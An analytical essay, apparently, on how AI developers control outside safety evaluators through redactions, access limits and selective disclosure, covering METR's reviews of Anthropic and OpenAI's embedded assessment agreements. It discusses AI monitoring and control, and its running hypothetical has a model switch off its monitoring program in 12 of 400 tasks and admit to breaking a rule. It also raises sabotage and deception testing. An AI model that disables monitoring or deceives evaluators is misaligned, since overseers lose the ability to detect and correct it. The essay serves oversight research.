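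METR also acknowledged holding back in its own reporting. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it called subjective, and some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told. It disputed relatively few redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

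Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because readers can't easily find out which of the four companies monitors its agents least carefully. That company also has less reason to improve its monitoring if its customers and employees can't tell that it is the worst.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because, if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has learned to control them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores,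 computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

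Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets out of the same computing power), and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

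The main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. On Anthropic's version of this index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A sceptical reader with only these numbers could believe that not much had changed. METR had seen more evidence, but couldn't show that reader why it was persuasive.

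METR's agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed. It also acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

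Two other disclosures concerned the investigation itself. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making its models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

These disclosures make clear that the public figures are only part of METR's case, but they can't show whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Outside scientists would be most useful for evidence like this, but they couldn't see it.

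Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report at all. He thought METR was hinting that its unpublished evidence was stronger than the case it could publish, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Legislators might be able to read the secret material without giving it to Anthropic's rivals. The public would benefit only indirectly, because it would have to trust the legislators' judgement as well as METR's.

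### When a secret is also a warning

Developers have good reasons to withhold some findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing and training. Malicious actors could use a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, or a description of the gaps in a company's monitoring. A new training method would be commercially sensitive. The risk of alarming customers or regulators is not a good reason to withhold a finding.

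An evaluator who has seen the full text can check whether a developer's stated reasons for redacting it are honest. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work. METR then considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

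Anthropic had made five redactions, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought the labels broadly appropriate, but considered one of the four passages commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but judged that in all five cases full disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR (2025) had also found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier sabotage report justified on balance.

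These reviews are some evidence that developers don't routinely use redaction to hide bad news, but they cover only one company and only the passages it marked as redacted. Anthropic also told METR things privately that were never in its report. For example, it had automatically scanned training tasks for any that might teach the model to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Anthropic's staff had made a basic check of those tasks and found nothing that looked more worrying than the rest. METR made the failure public but did not judge whether Anthropic should have included such facts in its own report.

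For many dangers, an evaluator can publish a warning and leave out sensitive details, such as instructions for a weapon. This is harder with research on acceleration, because the warning itself can be sensitive. Suppose a new method lets Northfield's AI systems do three times as much useful research as before. If an evaluator published this, rivals would learn that such a method exists and is worth looking for. But the public needs to know, because more dangerous models may now arrive sooner than anyone had planned.

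If Northfield redacts the figure as a trade secret, its reason is genuine, and an evaluator who applies METR's tests will probably find the label accurate. The redaction also helps Northfield avoid an alarming headline. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, and Northfield's managers may not know themselves. This example doesn't show that Anthropic used its November redactions to hide embarrassing findings. Anthropic allowed METR to publish an unflattering conclusion, which a company concerned only with its image would have tried to prevent.

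Secrecy looks like an excuse if the developer shares the same kind of fact when the news is good. For example, Northfield might boast to investors about how fast its research is going but call the figure a trade secret in a safety report. The evaluator can ask to publish something less precise, such as a range or a statement that the withheld evidence suggests faster progress than the public figures do.

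Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because rival companies will read it. Companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Publication also lets scientists who stand to gain much less than the companies' employees from moving fast examine the evidence. It also helps outsiders judge the evaluators, because they can't tell whether an evaluator that publishes only a verdict was careful or lenient.

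Cotra gave METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the essay's writer could. The Anthropic assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of that standard. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals and Cotra's hope of informing them don't always conflict, because a safety-minded company should want its rivals to copy a better way to monitor AI agents.

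### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. On October 1, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

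The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

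OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't say what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. An employee can be authorised to speak to an evaluator and still share something the authorisation didn't cover. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose views it finds inconvenient.

The researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged its staff from speaking freely about safety. This is plausible, though nobody has published a measurement of such an effect and the people making the claim have a grievance. An engineer who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR, but doesn't know which remark broke the rules, will find it safest to say very little. The evaluator may then write a mild report that the developer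 has no need to redact, because the evaluator never learned the worrying facts.

OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing any secrets by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. Clear rules would also protect the company, because an employee who broke them would find it hard to claim a misunderstanding.

### Signs of a filtered report

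The wording of a report often shows how much control the developer had, if the reader knows what each phrase leaves open.

| What the reader finds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "External experts tested the model", with no separate report | Who they were, and what they would have written themselves |
| "The developer reviewed this report for confidentiality" | Whether the contract also let the developer block conclusions |
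| "We removed nothing important to our conclusions" | How much the evaluator removed, and who decided what was important |
| No marked redactions | What the developer left out of the text from the start |
| A confident conclusion with little evidence | Whether the evidence is secret, weak or missing |

The fourth row describes a real case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But that part relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised.

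Missing details about the method are another sign. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who test safeguards describe the safeguards that were switched on, how they tried to get past them, the software they used and how much effort they were allowed. A report without these details may just be badly written, but either way readers can't tell whether its results are strong or weak. A report warrants the same caution if it gives a rate without the number of trials, or quotes a model's answers but not its reasoning when the evaluator had access to both.

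It also helps to know whether the developer was involved. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluation reports "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 reports listed, 12 are partnerships, and the other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. Readers of a partnership report should look for a statement of what the developer could remove, though such a report isn't necessarily less honest, and the evaluator may have had much better access.

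Some gaps show up only when a reader compares documents. If three Northfield system cards in a row give a rate of sabotage and the next gives none, the test may have become too easy to be useful, or the result may have been bad. An evaluator may also be missing from a system card after appearing in the previous three, or may never again mention a check it announced at the start of a project. Either gap could have a harmless explanation or a worrying one. A reader can ask Northfield and the evaluator separately what happened. If the evaluator replies that it isn't allowed to say, the reader at least learns that the evaluator didn't choose to stay silent.

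## The embedded evaluation agreements of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Transluce and Apollo Research published the main terms of their work inside OpenAI before they had any results. Readers can therefore work out in advance how much they would learn about a bad finding, and compare the terms with what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two months earlier.

### The September promises

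On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted every frontier developer to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would start at once, without waiting for its rivals. Its outside evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

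Amodei presented this as a remedy for selective disclosure. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Days later, OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

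Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. An ordinary employee can read internal messages, and often hears about a problem before anyone writes it up. Editorial independence could cover an evaluator's evidence or only its conclusions. Reuters describes Amodei's promise as a right to publish "key findings", which would not cover everything an evaluator learns.

On September 22, OpenAI published principles it wanted outside assessors to follow (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and they could request redactions. OpenAI wanted outsiders to check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It proposed only grey-box access for tests of its safeguards.

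Both companies also made a commitment to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic summarises it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a developer could keep it by hiring one evaluator for one narrow test and reserving the right to approve the report.

### The negotiations over publication

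The two companies were publicly promising independence, but Reuters reported on October 13 that both had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another.

The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. That would protect secrets, but it would also show the company which files its evaluators found suspicious, and staff might tell the evaluators less with a colleague in the room. Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI evidently didn't insist on such a ban for whole organisations, because METR was already working inside Anthropic when OpenAI announced plans to bring it in.

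*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it kept the right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models work. This reply confirms part of the account. New evaluators probably do make more mistakes, but a developer that replaced an experienced evaluator with a new one would regain its power over the report.

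OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. A small cut can matter as much as a large one if it removes the only number that supports a conclusion.

Reuters also saw a contract stating that the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, at least one developer has already accepted a term much more generous to evaluators than either company described in its reply.

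### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models. The assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted by Mowshowitz), including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

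| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
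| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals |
| Payment | – | No fee, under METR's own policy | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
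| Approval of the evaluator's staff | – | – | Required | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is bad | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| What employees say | Publishable if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI's general confirmation process | OpenAI's general confirmation process | OpenAI's general confirmation process |
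| Internal-only models | One of two public reports will cover internal use | – | Access to at least one; no publication of results | – |
| Escalation | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or that committee directly | OpenAI's general dispute process |

The plans with METR are the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to carry out two assessments and has only "preliminarily agreed" to the one on monitoring.

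Goodfire's role also differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. OpenAI may be willing to pay that much again, so a report that damages OpenAI could cost Goodfire's owners more than any fee.

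### Scope, time and access

Suppose Northfield has signed similar terms and, as in the earlier example, its model switches off a monitoring program in 12 of 400 tasks. Whether its evaluators find this depends first on which training runs they can examine. METR's alignment assessment will cover one run, which OpenAI selected. If Northfield's problem arose in a different run from the one its evaluators examined, they could miss it, and their right to publish would make no difference. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is still sensible, since that run may well produce its most capable model, and METR will set its own priorities within it.

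The short evaluation period could also weaken the finding. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so they will include Christmas and end around mid-January. An evaluator who read the first suspicious transcript in the fifth week would have about a week to learn how often the behaviour occurs and what triggers it. Northfield could then dismiss the result as preliminary, and it might be right.

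The evaluator might ask for more access to settle the question. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant such requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Under this clause, Northfield could still block the follow-up, but readers would know it had done so.

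### Payment and staff

Transluce accepts no fee, so OpenAI can't punish it for a bad finding by withholding payment. OpenAI has said that when it does pay evaluators, the payment never depends on the results.

The next assessment creates a stronger temptation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using "broader and deeper embedded access", but they haven't finalised the details. They may therefore be negotiating the larger project while Transluce writes up the pilot. Bolton and colleagues thought this kind of repeated dealing could bring back the incentive to please a client. There is no sign that Transluce will soften its findings, and because it has announced the plan, outsiders will notice if OpenAI drops it after a harsh report.

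OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could use this clause to keep out the person most likely to make a given finding, though not to remove the finding from a report. Most refusals would probably have ordinary reasons, but Transluce could guard against the others by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

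### What employees tell the evaluator

Suppose an engineer at Northfield tells the evaluator that the team ignored the monitor's alerts for a week because too many were false alarms. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the evaluator could publish this only if Northfield formally confirmed it or the evaluator could establish it from another source, such as the alert records. If Northfield declined to confirm it, the evaluator could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

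The rule has a fair purpose, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. But it can also expose the employees who spoke to the evaluator, and Apollo's right to explain doesn't prevent that. To ask for confirmation, the evaluator has to tell the company what it has heard, and if it has spoken to only a few people, the company may guess who said it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

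An employee with a concern therefore can't first raise it with Apollo in private. This would be a serious weakness at any company, and it matters more at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers in the industry, treats those dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI disputes that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

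### Redacting the evidence but not the finding

In the public summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

This clause would stop Northfield from deleting the sentence "The model interferes with its monitoring". Northfield could still ask the evaluator to remove the transcripts, the description of the monitor, the extracts from the model's reasoning and perhaps the figure of 12 in 400. Readers would then have very little evidence to check the conclusion against. If Northfield announced that the model had merely misread a confusing instruction, the evaluator could not quote the nine cases in which the model wrote that it was breaking a rule.

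The word "simply" weakens the protection further. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a developer that dislikes a finding will usually have a legitimate reason to redact the evidence for it. The ban stops a company from openly demanding a more favorable report, but it does much less to constrain one that reviews every page for trade secrets and checks the damaging pages most carefully.

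Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. These rights let an evaluator say that it saw strong evidence it is not allowed to publish. The value of such a statement depends on the evaluator's reputation. Readers of METR's study of Anthropic's research have already had to rely on METR's word about evidence they could not see.

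OpenAI's protocols also include what it calls responsible disclosure periods. In computer security, this is a delay that lets a company repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Such a delay makes sense if Northfield's monitor has a gap that other models could exploit. But by the time the finding appears, Northfield may be able to say that the problem is fixed, and readers will pay less attention. If the delay has no firm end date, it could in effect block publication.

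### Findings about internal-only models

Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish results about such models. If Northfield's misbehaving model were internal-only, the public would learn nothing about the 12 cases. The published report might contain only reassuring results about older models already on sale.

If Transluce's agreement follows OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the ban on publishing findings about an internal-only model would end when the company released the model. A model that alarmed the company too much to be released would stay internal-only, so the worst findings would go unpublished the longest.

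Because Transluce announced this restriction in advance, readers at least know that its silence about internal models is compulsory and that they can't infer anything from it. OpenAI has also been more flexible with other evaluators. METR's report in May drew conclusions about the agents that OpenAI and three other companies were using internally, and Apollo's second report will cover internal deployment. OpenAI may have been stricter with Transluce because of the particular model, but the subject of internal models is evidently not too secret to discuss.

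Some people outside OpenAI's management will still see findings that the public can't read. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Northfield's case, the directors could ask why the model was still in use, and managers could not later claim that nobody had told the board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, but it doesn't say who makes the final decision if the committee sides with the company.

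### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The plainest evidence that OpenAI hasn't given evaluators employee-like access is a statement by one of them, Transluce, that its access goes beyond what external evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research argued on September 29 that meaningful external testing requires employee-equivalent access. Seven weeks later, it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access" and described the project as a pilot towards embedded evaluations.

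Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Von Arx objects to these limits because employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who has to request specific documents can miss a problem that anyone reading the team's messages would notice in a day.

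Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support Korbak's complaint about access.

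OpenAI's defence is that embedded evaluation is new. It told NPR that no standards for it exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards when it announced its agreement with Accenture. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

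There are also good reasons not to open every internal message to outsiders, since many will concern personal matters or secrets unrelated to safety. But OpenAI could have opened only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and safety incidents, and Altman could have mentioned such limits when he made the promise.

The agreements look much better compared with OpenAI's earlier practice. As late as June 2026, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Five months later, Transluce has editorial control, both Transluce and Apollo can publicly describe their working conditions, and OpenAI's directors will receive findings that the company has not edited. Outsiders will also examine checkpoints and monitoring records from training, which tests of a finished model cannot cover.

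Mowshowitz accepts both sides of this argument. OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible evaluators, but the result doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. That is a reason to suspect that the weaker promise has replaced the stronger one. The follow-up with Transluce will be a fair test, because by then OpenAI can no longer say it has never tried this before.

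OpenAI has come fairly close to keeping its commitments on publication, at least for conclusions about released models, but it has fallen much further short on access.

### Anthropic's evaluators and the first results

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said it looks for qualities including expertise and independence, which means evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test more easily than Accenture's Faculty does.

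METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic's research is the most substantial result so far from inside either company. The study took eleven weeks, so METR must have started by late August, before Amodei promised publication without editorial control. The redactions may therefore reflect earlier terms than the ones Anthropic offers now. Anthropic could still have waived its right to redact, since Amodei had said that the commitment took effect immediately.

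OpenAI's redaction clauses have not yet had a comparable test. Transluce's six-week evaluation was only beginning in early December 2026, and Apollo's four-month evaluation will run until about March 2027.

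## What the record shows about shopping and selective reporting

Developers have occasionally published a flattering result and withheld a less flattering one. But there is no publicly known case of a developer dropping an outside evaluator because of its findings. How much this absence means depends on what would count as proof and how likely such a case would be to become public.

### What would prove each charge

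Proving evaluation shopping requires proving a motive. Suppose an evaluator reports that Northfield's model sabotages code, and Northfield hires a different evaluator for its next model. Northfield may have switched because the old evaluator was too busy, too expensive or careless with secrets. An email in which a manager gave the finding as the reason would be better proof, as would a witness to the decision. Records of many contracts could also prove shopping if they showed that developers rehire lenient evaluators more often than equally skilled strict ones. An evaluator that a developer avoided from the start is harder to identify because there is no contract to find.

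To show selective disclosure, one needs evidence that an unpublished result exists and that it would change a fair reader's view of the published ones, but not proof of motive. A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Judging this requires knowing how many versions it tested and whether customers got the version with the published score.

In the table below, "documented" means outsiders can check the facts or someone with direct knowledge has confirmed them. "Suggestive" means the facts fit the charge and an innocent explanation about equally well. "Absent" means there is no public evidence, though the conduct may still have occurred.

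| Charge | Tests of general ability | Safety tests and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only the most favourable version | Documented | Absent |
| Withholding results that would change the picture | Documented | Documented once, on a narrow point; otherwise suggestive |
| Dropping or avoiding an evaluator because of its findings | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI's secret funding of the FrontierMath benchmark fits none of these rows, because it involved hiding a contract rather than a result.

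### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Developers advertise high scores, and journalists report them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that developers were testing in secret, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They found that the Arena let a few developers privately test many versions of a model at once without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and another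 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by university groups and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

Publishing only the best of several scores is misleading because the best score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

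The margin of error for each identical copy was about 20 points. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good with the same margin of error, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' simulation also shows a gain from private testing, but its size is unclear because they report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

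A more direct example came in April 2025, when Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised a score that put its Maverick model second on the Arena's leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't completely concealed the difference. The Arena's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the rules.

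The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which they said contained factual errors and misleading claims. In 2024, they had publicly described their policy on testing unreleased models, and they said any developer was welcome to submit more models. They also thought it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use. In their view, the paper's simulation failed to distinguish choosing a better model from inflating its score.

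The last objection is partly right. A developer that builds 27 versions and releases the one people like best has made a better product. Its score is misleading only to the extent that luck raised it, and new votes after the release can gradually correct for that. But they can't correct the score of a version the developer never releases, as with Maverick. The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they acknowledge that their experience there prompted the study.

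This is only indirect evidence about safety tests. It shows that several developers tested heavily in private when doing so was easy and they didn't have to publish the scores. Outside safety tests are much harder to repeat, since an evaluator that needs three weeks for one version can't test 27 versions before a launch. The rewards are different too, because a high rank on a popular leaderboard attracts customers, while few customers read system cards.

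Choosing the best version is also less clearly wrong in a safety test. A developer that tests 27 versions for deception and releases the one that deceives least has used the test well, but readers still need to know that there were 27. Suppose every version deceives users in 3 percent of trials, and the developer runs 100 trials of each. There is about a 73 percent chance that at least one version will show no deception. A system card that reported "no deception in 100 trials" for that version would be accurate, but the model would be no safer than the other 26. Developers' own automated tests are cheap enough to make this possible, though nobody has shown that a developer has done it.

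### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints because the developer published its safety report late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained too little detail to judge the tests.

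OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A month later it published some of the model's safety scores on a web page. Anthropic's tests that summer found the model relatively willing to help with harmful requests, a tendency that a system card could have reported.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities.

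The delays are documented, but they only suggest that any of these companies may have been hiding a bad result. A developer in a hurry to launch would also publish late, and none of the later documents revealed a finding that obviously explained the wait. The delays still mattered, because customers used Grok 4 for six weeks before they could read xAI's account of its dangers. During that time, outsiders could not tell what tests xAI had run, and in Dye's theory this kind of doubt protects a company that stays silent.

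It is often hard to say whether a late report breaks a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some developers had weakened theirs without explaining why. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 similarly depended on its freedom to decide which of its models counted as frontier models.

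In 2026, several large developers routinely published detailed reports, and California began requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. *A Science of Scheming*, from Apollo Research, lists Apollo's contributions to six system cards between February and July 2026, four from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic also began publishing periodic risk reports, which cover its models and practices more broadly.

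Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. They can use a model internally for months, or abandon it after alarming test results, without having to publish one. The published cards therefore describe models that developers considered safe enough to release, and they can't show how often models fail safety testing.

### What Anthropic's August risk report left out

The clearest documented case of selective disclosure in a safety report is a small one. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic expressed doubt that it left out of the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it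 also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

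The omission matters because the public sentence told readers which side of a line Anthropic was on. The sentence matched the company's best estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no effect on anyone's safety. But readers who learned that Anthropic thought it might be on the other side would have had reason to ask what it planned to do next. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the filing doesn't show that the August sentence was false.

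The case also counts in Anthropic's favour. Outsiders know about the difference only because Anthropic let METR read the private version and publish a comparison. Anthropic could have hidden its doubts about the factor of two by redacting this review as heavily as it redacted METR's assessment of its research, which came out on the same day.

METR had already criticised the previous edition of the risk report. In its updated review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also questioned a survey of Anthropic's staff, because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR (2026) published its original review in May alongside the update, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, so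 readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

### What David Robinson alleged

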